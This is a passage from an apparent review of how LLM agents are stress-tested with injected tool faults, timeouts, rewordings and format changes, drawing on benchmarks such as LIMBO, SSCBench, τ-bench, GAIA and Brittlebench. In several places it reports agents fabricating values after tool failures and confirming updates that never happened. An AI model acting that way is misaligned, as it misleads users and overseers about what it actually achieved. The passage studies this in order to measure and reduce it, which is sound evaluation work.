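Kraishan's explanation is that the calculator models only had to judge one result, while an agent in a long conversation also has to follow a plan. That can't be the full reason, because the ToolMaze agents were also in the middle of long tasks, and the warning helped most of them. The kind of error is a likelier reason. A model can redo a small sum or recognize a negative price, but no instruction will help it notice that a plausible number is 30% too high. The ToolMaze warning also told agents specifically to check for missing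 fields, unreasonable values and wrong types, while Kraishan's was a general reminder that only one pair of models received.

A result from Kaynar and colleagues fits this explanation. They told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, the share of runs with a false answer fell from 15% to 6% when a permission was refused, but went from 38% to 40% when a result was silently shortened. An agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

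### Admitting that a tool is broken

An agent that can't get the right result can still tell the user. Kaynar and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using real files and databases in an isolated environment, with 30 tasks, nine types of fault and 2,100 faulty runs. They classified each final answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data without warning, they failed honestly in 22.2% of runs and fabricated in 38.3%.

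In one case, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing and correctly summed the data it had. But every task offered another way to get the full data, so an agent that checked for missing rows could have found them.

The researchers injected three different responses at the same point in the same tasks to separate the effect of a fault's content from that of its type and position. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Better models fabricated less often but still did it. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only 5.5% of all faulty runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

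Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made the honest answer easier to define by using tools that never returned a usable value, however often the agent tried. The only correct reply was to report the failure. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received 688 questions, such as a request for an account balance. An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one.

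Under a typical business prompt, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool's response had an error status, and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". The definition of dishonesty is broad, since it includes repeating a redacted or garbled value as the answer as well as inventing a balance.

The share of dishonest answers fell to 0.87% when the researchers changed the prompt to require a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval had worked or failed. This again fits the idea that instructions help when the fault is visible, since a redacted or empty field is easy to recognize once the model has to check for it. A larger Gemini model assigned the labels, and one person checked a sample of 30.

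These rates depend on the prompts and tools as well as the model, so a good result in one test does not guarantee honesty in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

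## When an injected fault is a valid test

An injected fault is a valid test if the result depends on how the agent handled the fault, rather than on a quirk of the injector or the scoring. A tester can't establish this by checking that the task stayed the same, because a fault changes the agent's situation on purpose. Instead, the test must meet five conditions, each of which could fail in Mia Li's booking.

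| Condition | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The fault reaches the agent | The scaffold repeats the failed search, and the agent sees only the correct result |
| It changes only what the tester meant to change | A false fare in the search results makes the booking tool reject the payment |
| The goal stays reachable, or an honest report of failure counts as correct | The booking tool stays down for the whole run, but the scorer still expects a reservation |
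| The agent could have found out that something was wrong | The search shows a $255 fare as $350, and no other tool gives the price |
| The fault resembles one that occurs in live services | The error message explains exactly how to recover, which real messages seldom do |

### Whether the fault reached the agent

An injector can select a call for a fault without the agent ever seeing an error, as when hidden retries cut Princeton's 20% fault rate to about 2.1%. A fault attached to a particular tool also never fires if the agent doesn't call that tool. Kraishan attached two of the four faults this way. The missing-tool fault fired in 71% of runs and the renamed parameter (schema drift) in 74%. Timeouts fired in 99% of runs and corrupted results in 97%, because they could affect any tool. Kraishan picked the targeted tools from a reference solution to each task, but an agent may take another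 route or fail before it reaches them.

Before collecting any data, Kraishan ran an automatic self-test of the injector on every task. It checked that:

- clean runs contained no injected fault;
- each fault fired exactly once, at or after the planned step;
- a corrupted result kept its data type, and the stored data behind it stayed untouched;
- the same inputs produced the same fault every time.

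A self-test like this can show that the injector works when the right call arrives, but the agent may still never send that call. Kraishan therefore excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 runs.

This exclusion can bias the comparison because the agent's own behavior determines which runs count. It removes failures in which the agent gets stuck before calling the missing tool, and successes in which the agent completes the task without ever calling it. The clean runs aren't filtered this way. Kraishan acknowledges the problem, and it's hard to tell in which direction it biases the result.

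The exclusion also affects the size of the measured drop. After it, agents reached the same end state as a clean run in 39.9% of runs with a missing tool, compared with 63.3% when nothing was wrong. If the excluded runs would have matched at the clean rate, including them would raise the missing-tool figure to about 46.7% and shrink the drop from 23 percentage points to 17. The larger drop applies to agents that tried to use the tool, while the smaller one applies to a service that loses a tool some agents never needed. A fairer baseline for the larger drop would be clean runs of the same tasks in which the agent called that tool.

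A fault can fire without changing anything. One fault tested by Kaynar and colleagues returned only part of a tool's result. It fired in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of those the output had nothing to degrade, for example because it was a single row. They kept these runs in their results, along with 118 runs across all faults in which the fault never fired. This avoids the selection problem but dilutes the effect. The fabrication rate for partial results was 38.3% (124 of 324 runs), but only 223 runs delivered degraded data. If all 124 false answers came from those runs, the rate among them was 56%. Reporting both kinds of figure, as Iannillo and colleagues did with their drops of 60% and 67%, makes this assumption unnecessary.

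### One change at a time

Injected faults often have side effects. Suppose the injector raises a $255 fare to $350 in the search results, but the booking tool checks each payment against the airline's own price. When the agent tries to pay $350, it gets an explicit error, so the test measures how the agent handles an explicit fault instead of the silent one intended.

The testing software can also affect the agent when no fault is active. Iannillo and colleagues checked for this by comparing 450 runs in which their proxy passed every message through unchanged with 450 runs without the proxy. They found no significant difference in any of 18 comparisons, so the proxy probably didn't cause the large drop they measured under faults.

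A subtler problem is that adding one fault can unintentionally change others. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle payments with uncertain outcomes, the fault engine at one point drew random numbers only for certain combinations of event and system. With a design like that, an added fault can shift every later draw, so two runs that should differ in one fault may differ in several. Giving each fault its own stream of random numbers would prevent this.

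### A booking that times out

When a booking call times out, the agent sees the same message in three quite different situations.

| What happened to the booking call | What a lookup shows straight afterwards | Result of sending the call again |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No reservation | One reservation |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | One reservation | Two reservations |
| It is still running and will finish later | No reservation | Two reservations |

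A sensible agent looks up the reservations first and repeats the call only if the new reservation is missing, although this check doesn't help if the original call is still running.

Scoring has to account for whether the injector let the first call run. Counting every retry as a recovery would reward double bookings. An end-state check avoids that mistake, but if the first call did not run, it would still pass an agent that retried without checking.

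*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) replayed recorded agent actions, such as updating a support ticket, and interrupted them at different points. A record kept at the service, separate from the agent software's own log, showed which actions had taken effect. In 500 trials on each of two computers, the service was meant to act and its reply to get lost or arrive late. The injector left no receipt to show which of these had happened, so Xu classed all of these trials as unknown and ran a new set with receipts. In the new set, the simpler setups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while a setup that kept a durable record and checked with the service repeated none. The simpler setups also resent the request in the other 34 trials, but the service rejected it because the first request had already changed the case's status.

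Xu fixed the model's responses in advance, so that test concerns the software around the model. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests live agents with LIMBO, a benchmark with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The timeout message is byte-for-byte identical in all three situations, and a ledger records every action that takes effect. To check that nothing else revealed the situation to the agents, Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out call had gone through. The agents' first action matched in 87% of these pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same situation (82%).

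The six strongest models almost always handled a lost reply correctly. They checked whether the action had gone through before retrying, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the original call was still running, the same habit led to duplicates in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still duplicated the action, mostly because they counted the wait from the error rather than from when the original call would finish, which they didn't know.

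Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If the original booking never ran, an agent that reliably completes the task must eventually send it again, say within ten minutes. Suppose instead that the original is still running and will finish after twenty minutes. For the first ten minutes the agent sees the same thing it would see if the call had never run, so it sends the booking again and the customer ends up with two reservations. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest a call can take.

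A double booking is weak evidence against an agent if all it could do was check a lookup that doesn't show calls still in progress. LIMBO also lets the agent report that the outcome is uncertain, or ask a simulated human operator who can see what happened. When a service had no lookup, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs with faults that had taken effect and duplicated the action in 13%. With an up-to-date lookup available, they duplicated it in 28%, because they relied on a check that could not show a call still in progress.

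Some services also accept an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. In a comparison with four models, offering keys for every action that needed one cut duplicates from 61% to 9% when the original call was still running. The result of such a test depends at least as much on the service's interface as on the agent, so a tester should report which kind of interface the agent had.

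Even with a reliable ledger, an agent can reach a good final state by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores the decision separately from its outcome. It counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt had no effect and can't have one later. It then replays each decision in all three situations. In one test, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and a worthless second one described as a "candidate recovery key". The model used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the worthless one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. The 10 retries with the valid key succeeded in every situation, for 30 successful replays. The 11 with the worthless key succeeded only in the situation where the original call never ran. A tester who had tried only that situation would have counted 21 successes, 11 of them from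 unjustified retries.

### When the goal is out of reach

If the booking tool never recovers, the tester can provide another route, such as a second booking tool, or redefine the correct outcome as leaving the database unchanged and being honest with the customer. LIMBO takes the second approach for lasting outages, where the agent should stop and report the problem. The study by Kaynar and colleagues has a separate category for honest failures, which serves the same purpose.

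Without one of these arrangements, the score partly measures how easily the model can do without the tools. In the tests by Iannillo and colleagues, scores fell by 97% on tasks that needed live data about games but only 19% on unit conversions. A model needs a tool to get current game statistics, but it can convert miles to kilometers from memory, and one run that did all its conversions that way scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

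It can be hard to tell whether a goal is reachable. Kaynar and colleagues designed every task to have an alternative route, yet agents found the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs when the operating system denied access to a file. The test also prevented agents from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that ban, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the same 24 tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The ban therefore accounted for much of DeepSeek's poor performance. But an agent's owner may not want it to override permissions, and in that case it is better for the agent to report that it failed, so the task has to state what the agent may repair.

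Some benchmarks explicitly require the program that generates the disturbances to keep the goal reachable. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) searches for prompts that make a language model generate the most damaging noise for a strong reference agent while keeping the task solvable. Without this constraint, the easiest way to lower the agent's score would be to make the task impossible. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) also requires each noisy task to keep the clean task's goal, correct answer and scoring, and the agent must still be able to reach the evidence it needs.

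### Whether the agent could have found out

When a tool falsely confirms a flight change and the agent tells the customer that it is done, the agent may have ignored a record that showed otherwise, or it may never have looked. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark to distinguish these cases. It adds four silent faults to τ-bench's retail and airline tasks:

- the return date in a reservation moves to before the outbound flight;
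- a payment method appears in the wrong category;
- an ordered item appears with the wrong option;
- an update to a reservation doesn't happen, although the tool reports success.

For each fault, the researchers specify in advance what would prove the information false. This counterevidence must meet five requirements:

- **Authority:** its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false information. The airline's database qualifies, but a remark by the agent doesn't.
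- **Entity:** it concerns the same reservation, order item or other object.
- **Scope:** it concerns the same state or request. To disprove a reported update, the agent must read the reservation after the attempt and before any later update changes the same field.
- **Independence:** it comes from information that the injector has not altered to match the false version.
- **Sufficiency:** together with the task and the tool descriptions, it lets the agent see the contradiction. Facts known only to the tester don't count. A gap between the order price and today's catalog price isn't enough, for example, because no rule says that the two must agree.

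A case enters the benchmark only if the agent could obtain such evidence before it first uses the affected fact. Any message, tool call or handoff to a human that depends on the fact counts as a use, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong, but a lookup that only checks it does not. For each case, the researchers had to record a sequence of permitted steps in the same faulty environment that reveals the evidence in time. If they found none, they treated the case as unresolved, because a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. They screened candidates until they had 30 cases for each fault, or 120 in total.

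An agent may still never take those steps, so He et al. sort runs into three classes. In a "pre" run, the counterevidence appears before the first use. In a "late" run, it appears only after the first use, and in an "absent" run, it never appears.

The study tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. A model received a faulted case only if it had first solved the clean version. Unlike Kraishan's exclusion, this filter is applied before the fault, so it can't depend on how the agent reacts. But it gives the models different sets of cases, which matters when comparing their results.

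The main analysis uses one run per model and case. In the cases with a wrong return date or a wrong payment category, the same response contains both the false information and the evidence against it, so every run is a pre run. Yet the agents relied on the impossible return date in all 149 runs and on the wrong payment category in 89 of 150. Agents evidently do not always compare one field with another, even when both are in the same response.

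### What each denominator supports

The suppressed update gives the most varied results, because the agent has to fetch the evidence itself. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated the update as real. Of those, the agent saw the unchanged record before relying on the update in 17 runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The published counts for each model are enough to classify all 141 runs, and different claims require different groups of runs.

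| Claim | Runs to divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents treat a suppressed update as real | All 141 runs | 101 (72%) |
| Agents see the unchanged record before relying on the update | All 141 runs | 57 (40%) |
| Agents treat the update as real after seeing the unchanged record | The 57 pre runs | 17 (30%) |
| Agents that adopted the update had seen the record in time | The 101 runs with adoption | 17 (17%) |

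The 72% is a sound measure of how far the false confirmation spreads, but not of how often agents ignore evidence, since most of these agents had not seen any in time. The rate at which agents ignore evidence is 30%, based on only 57 runs, 29 of them from GPT-5.6 Luna.

Results for individual models show how misleading the overall rate can be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra adopted the false update in every run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged record in its 30 runs, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to that evidence. Terra saw the record in time in only two of its 25 runs. Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false update once.

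Small interface details can change which claims a test can support. Four of the models repeated the suppressed-update test without a cue that had prompted them to re-read the reservation. The number of runs with early evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The second version can show that agents fail to check, but not how they respond to contrary evidence. The comparison also doesn't prove that early evidence alone prevents adoption, because removing the cue may have changed the agents' behavior in other ways.

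Recovery later in the run is a separate question. Of the 27 agents that saw the record too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false update by the end. Of the 17 that saw it in time but relied on the update anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end. An agent that corrects itself may not have undone the damage, so a tester would have to check the final state of the database.

All these figures depend on finding the moment of first use in a long conversation. Three people independently reviewed 120 runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final human labels on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs, and on the timing class in 66 of the 70 runs where it applied. A general-purpose language-model judge did much worse. It was given the run, the tool descriptions and the company's policy, but it wrongly reported adoption in 15 of 22 runs where the agent had met a fault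 without relying on it. It seems to have detected that something was wrong and attributed the problem to the agent.

### Faults from live services

A fault can meet the other four conditions and still be unlike anything an agent will encounter in use. Records of past failures are one source of realistic faults. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) analyzed 833 reports of confirmed faults from projects that offer tools to agents and sorted them into 27 groups. These include timeouts and less obvious problems, such as a setting that the server accepts but never applies. In a survey, 55 developers had encountered 20 of the 27 groups on average, and every group was familiar to at least one of them. This is good evidence that the faults exist, though it doesn't show how often each occurs in operation.

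Iannillo and colleagues derived a mix of faults from failure reports, with 71% explicit errors, 19% plausible or malformed wrong content, and 10% delays and hanging calls. Rabanser and colleagues use a quite different mix, in which timeouts alone make up 30%. Neither mix was measured from live traffic.

The injector can also fail to deliver a realistic mix of faults. In an experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, one-off and intermittent faults made up almost 9% of the planned mix, but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired (about 0.5%). Some imbalance was inevitable, since a permanent fault fires again on every later call. But intermittent faults also fired less often than intended, because the injector's schedule for them didn't match the formula behind its settings. The experiment therefore tested almost only permanent faults, and the researchers say that it can't characterize the other kinds.

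The wording of errors needs the same care. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used tool servers for *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026). About a third include instructions on what to do next, and many of those are written for human developers. Of the 67 instructions for login problems, 62 involve a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, none of which is available to an agent that can only call the server's tools.

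In tests with five OpenAI models, the agents followed the instructions in the error messages. Only 6% recovered after GitHub's real rate-limit message, "Wait before retrying." Recovery rose to 88% when the message specified which call to repeat. Injecting helpful, made-up messages would therefore make agents look far more robust than they are with the real service. It is safest to copy the messages of the services the agent will actually use, then check that the agent has a permitted way to respond to them.

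## Rewording the task and changing formats

Unlike tool faults, rewordings and format changes leave every service working and the correct outcome unchanged, so the tester can keep the original answer key. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that format changes barely reduce most agents' performance, while rewording greatly reduces it for some. The reported scores support this conclusion on GAIA, but much less clearly on τ-bench.

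### How GPT-4o rewords a task

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewords the tasks. It receives each task instruction with a prompt for one of four strengths of rewording. The stronger settings use a higher sampling temperature, which makes the rewordings more varied.

| Strength | Temperature | What GPT-4o changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice, small shifts in structure |
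| Medium | 0.8 | Order of the information, sentence structure, point of view |
| Strong | 0.9 | Everything but the meaning, as casual speech or in the voice of a particular kind of person, with some information only implied |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments, careless capitals and punctuation |

The published results use the naturalistic setting, which imitates people typing in a hurry. Suggested changes in its prompt include lowercase letters, abbreviations such as "pls", self-corrections, hedges and missing articles. The prompt also requires, in capitals, that all the original information be kept. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. GPT-4o reworded this as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In the strong setting, a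 customer's wish to leave after 11 a.m. became "I'm not a morning person so nothing before 11 AM please".

GPT-4o writes five reworded versions of each task, which makes 825 for the GAIA questions and 130 for the airline tasks. A program then strips stray formatting and discards any version shorter than ten characters, which removes empty output but not versions that have lost a detail. Rabanser and colleagues generate the versions once and store them, so all 15 agents are tested on the same ones. This is fairer than writing new versions for each agent, but one bad rewording counts against every agent.

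The prompt requires GPT-4o to keep every detail of the task, which limits what the test can measure. The requirement is sensible, because removing a travel date, for example, would change the task. But real customers forget details, contradict themselves, or mention something only at the end. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can handle an unusual style, not that it can handle an incomplete request. The definition of the score also mentions translations, though none of the four strengths includes any.

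### A customer in between

On GAIA, the agent reads the reworded question directly, but on τ-bench the simulated customer gets the rewording and the agent sees only the messages that customer writes. The customer could therefore respond to an instruction full of typos with a tidy opening message. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues add a style directive to the simulated customer's standing instructions. For the strong setting, the directive asks the customer to use contractions, filler words such as "um" and phrases such as "sounds good", while still giving all the necessary information.

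The customer in the reworded runs therefore has both a new script and new instructions about how to talk, unlike in the clean runs. Either change could cause a failure that isn't the agent's fault. If Mia Li's script now says "11ish or later", for example, the simulator might accept a 10:50 flight that it would have refused under the original wording. The end-state check would then fail an agent that had booked what the customer agreed to. A tester can find such cases by reading the customer's side of the failed conversations.

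Passing the reworded task through a simulated customer can also make the test milder. A language model writes the customer's lines in the clean condition too, so their wording can vary from run to run, and the baseline already includes some natural rewording. The agent can also ask the customer when something is unclear, which it cannot do on GAIA. Airline policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, which can reveal a misunderstanding.

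### What a format change does to a tool

In τ-bench, the format changes affect what passes between the agent and its tools. At mild intensity, only names change, from snake_case to camelCase. Medium intensity, which the study uses, also changes how dates and times are written and wraps each response in an extra layer. Severe intensity adds abbreviations, rearranges nested data and mixes in irrelevant text. In one severe example, "basic_economy" becomes "Y", the code airlines normally use for full-fare economy, so even a careful agent could mistake the fare.

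The paper illustrates medium intensity with a flight record:

| Item | Original response | Changed response |
|---|---|---|
| Flight number | `"flight_number": "HAL123"` | `"flightNumber": "HAL123"` |
| Departure | `"scheduled_departure_time_est": "14:00:00"` | `"scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "2:00 PM"` |
| State of the flight | `"status": "confirmed"` | `"status": "CONFIRMED"` |
| Outer layer | None | `"status": "success"`, with the record inside `"data"` |

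The changed response has two fields called "status". The outer one means the call worked, and the inner one means the flight is confirmed. Ordinary software written for the old format would fail because it would look for the flight number under a name that no longer exists. A language model can interpret the new field names from context, so it has a good chance of handling the changed format.

If the tool's description now lists "reservationId" instead of "reservation_id", the agent must also use the new name in its calls. The testing software translates the name back before the tool runs, so the airline's programs and database stay unchanged and the end-state check needs no adjustment.

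Rabanser and colleagues describe this reverse translation only for parameter names. If the software doesn't also translate values, it could cause failures itself. For instance, a flight record might give the date in the American order, and an agent that copied it into a flight search could get no results because the search still expected the original order. A real airline that changed its date format would presumably change it for both the dates its system returns and the dates it accepts. Testers should first check that the tools accept every format they return.

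GAIA has no fixed set of airline tools, so the format changes there are different. Some affect what the agent finds, for example by adding headers and footers to web pages or rearranging search results. Others alter the question. In the paper's example, a question about the population of Paris on 2024-01-15 becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you."

This is in effect a clumsy rewording, so on GAIA the format score doesn't isolate how the agent handles tools, and it partly overlaps with the rewording score. The overall robustness score still averages these two scores with the fault score, as if each measured something separate.

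### The scores on each benchmark

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA covers all 15 agents. Their format scores range from 0.91 to 1.00, and eight are perfect. Their rewording scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, and six are below 0.80. One of those six agents answers 68.5% of the questions correctly in the clean condition. Its rewording score is a ratio of 0.77, which means it answers only about 53% correctly after rewording, or about 26 fewer of the 165 questions. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to these losses, since an agent that answers only 34.4% of the questions correctly has a perfect rewording score.

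The τ-bench averages for the same 15 agents are calculated from Princeton's main table, which gives each agent's mean over the two benchmarks. The figures for two OpenAI models combine Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* with the matching rows of the GAIA table.

| Agent | GAIA, format | GAIA, rewording | τ-bench, format | τ-bench, rewording |
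|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On GAIA, the gap is as large as Rabanser and colleagues suggest. On τ-bench it almost disappears, and GPT-5.5 loses more from changed formats than from rewording. This seems to conflict with their statement that format scores on τ-bench are close to 1.0. Princeton University's separate τ-bench table of 13 agents suggests how both could be true. Nine agents have a perfect format score, but three score between 0.72 and 0.85. If the 15 agents follow the same pattern, most have perfect format scores and a few lower the average.

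The τ-bench differences between individual agents are too small to support much. In the clean condition, GPT-5.5 completes an average of 20.7 of the 26 tasks. Its format score of 0.919 corresponds to 19. GPT-5.2 goes from 15.7 tasks to 14. Each loses fewer than two tasks, which run-to-run variation could easily explain. (Both results come out almost exactly as whole numbers, so each agent probably did the tasks only once with changed formats.)

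Rabanser and colleagues report that the newest models do somewhat better with reworded tasks. GPT-5.5 has higher rewording scores than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks. The improvement is modest, however, and some accurate agents in the GAIA table still have ratios of 0.86 and 0.88.

### Why GAIA suffers more

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. In customer service, cancelling a flight takes the same few tool calls however the customer phrases the request, so a slight misreading does little harm. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may run different searches and open different pages, and every later step then builds on what it found there.

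If that were the main reason, rewording should do the most harm to questions that need many steps. GAIA can be used to check this, since its easiest questions take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more. The study's main text reports no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty. Its appendix describes robustness as stable across levels except for the rewording scores, but doesn't specify whether those rise or fall with difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but these results don't confirm it.

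Memorized answers could also contribute to the drop in score. Princeton now blocks common sites that host GAIA's answers, but a model may still have learned those answers in training. It may then recall an answer when the question's wording is familiar and fail to when it isn't. In that case, the drop would show that the clean score was too high, and the agent might be no more fragile than any other. Comparing old questions with newly written ones would help to separate memorization from fragility.

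GAIA's strict scoring matters too, since a rewording that blurs the requested unit or rounding can turn a correct finding into a wrong answer.

Untidy text by itself seems to do little harm. The format changes to GAIA questions include lowercase letters, another date notation and a misplaced "please", yet the average format score is 0.98. The larger losses probably come from what GPT-4o changes beyond the surface, such as word choice, the order of information, and which details stand out. They could also come from typos in names that the agent has to search for, which the naturalistic setting allows and the format changes don't appear to include.

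### Separating typos from paraphrases

A naturalistic rewording mixes typos, abbreviations and new sentence structures, so you can't tell from the score which change lowered it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta and last revised in October 2026, applied such changes one at a time. It tests models on questions rather than agents on tasks. Its main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The model answers with a letter and has no tools to call or customer to consult.

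The changes fall into four classes:

- Word-level noise consists of typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Additions give the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase alongside the question.
- Paraphrases are new versions of the question by GPT-4o, with other words, another sentence structure or no restrictions.

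The table gives each model's clean accuracy in percent, then the percentage points it lost under the most damaging change in each class. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
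| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model loses at least six points to word-level noise, and every model except GPT-5 loses very little to paraphrasing. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the GAIA result, where surface changes had little effect and GPT-4o's rewordings had a much larger one.

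Part of the contrast comes from how heavy the noise is. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few people make that many. In a separate test with two large open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as the number of typos rose, so one or two typos should reduce it much less. The way the table's figures were chosen also makes word-level noise look worse, because that class has six kinds of change and the others have three each, which gives it more chances to include a very damaging one.

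Averaging the changes within each class gives a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 then loses 3.2 points to word-level noise and 0.1 to paraphrase, which is still a clear difference. GPT-5 loses nearly the same amount to each, 5.5 and 5.0 points.

GPT-5's results are also odd because its losses depend so little on the type of change. Apart from padding, all 12 changes lowered its score by between 3.6 and 9.3 points. Merely adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The losses may therefore have some cause other than the wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they cannot separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. They also note that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

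More reasoning may not make a model much more robust, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy rose, but typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

Padding is closer to a format change than to a rewording. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost less than two points with any kind of padding. This fits the high format scores of the agents in the Princeton study, which all use commercial models. An agent that runs on a small open model may be more sensitive to format changes.

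Making several changes to a task at once usually hurts performance more than making one. In a test of paired changes with Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some combinations lowered performance by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order of the changes also mattered. Naturalistic rewordings combine several changes in every sentence, so adding up the losses from separate tests would not predict their effect.

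### Changes in the rankings

Even a modest average drop in performance can alter which model looks best. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, to measure how much the order shifted. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, but it stayed at 0.84 or above with paraphrases and at 0.91 with spaces around punctuation.

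The 63% counts any swap in rank, including one between neighbors, and the three Qwen models start only about three points apart. Two close models could also swap if the tester reran the original questions. The figure is a good reason not to read much into a narrow lead, but it doesn't mean that strong and weak models regularly trade places.

Rewording can also change how agents rank. On GAIA, the agent with 68.5% clean accuracy is ahead of GPT-5.5, which has 62.8%. Multiplying by their ratios of 0.77 and 0.91 gives about 53% and 57% after rewording, so GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The accuracies after rewording are more useful for choosing an agent for customers who type carelessly.

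### Exact strings in code and tool calls

The part of *Brittlebench* closest to an agent's work is HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Word-level noise made performance on it collapse almost completely. The models usually took the right approach but copied the damaged words into their programs. One wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run because of the spaces inside the names.

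HumanEval's prompts contain the start of the program the model has to complete. Splitting words there damages the code as well as the request, so the collapse is not good evidence that models misunderstand messy language. It does show what happens when noise alters a string the model has to reproduce exactly.

Tool calls often contain strings that must be exact, such as IDs, reservation numbers and file names. An agent can work out what "seatle" means, but it can't work out the right user ID from one with a wrong digit, and a lookup with the wrong ID will either fail or return another customer's record. A program that perturbs agent tasks should therefore leave these strings unchanged, unless the tester wants to know whether the agent will ask for a correction. In that case, the scoring must treat asking for a correction as the correct behavior.

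### Whether a model's paraphrase makes the task easier

Paraphrasing caused only small losses in *Brittlebench*. The models may be insensitive to wording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier when paraphrasing them. Romanou and colleagues raise both possibilities but don't determine which is correct.

All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models, by 1.8 to 3.2 points for the smaller and 1.9 to 2.4 for the larger. This is suspicious, because a change that only tested robustness should not consistently improve the results. A language model tends to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which is the most common kind in other models' training data. Romanou and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Jiuding Sun, Chantal Shaib and Byron Wallace, in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered performance. That comparison is suggestive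 at best, because the earlier work varied the instructions and tested other models.

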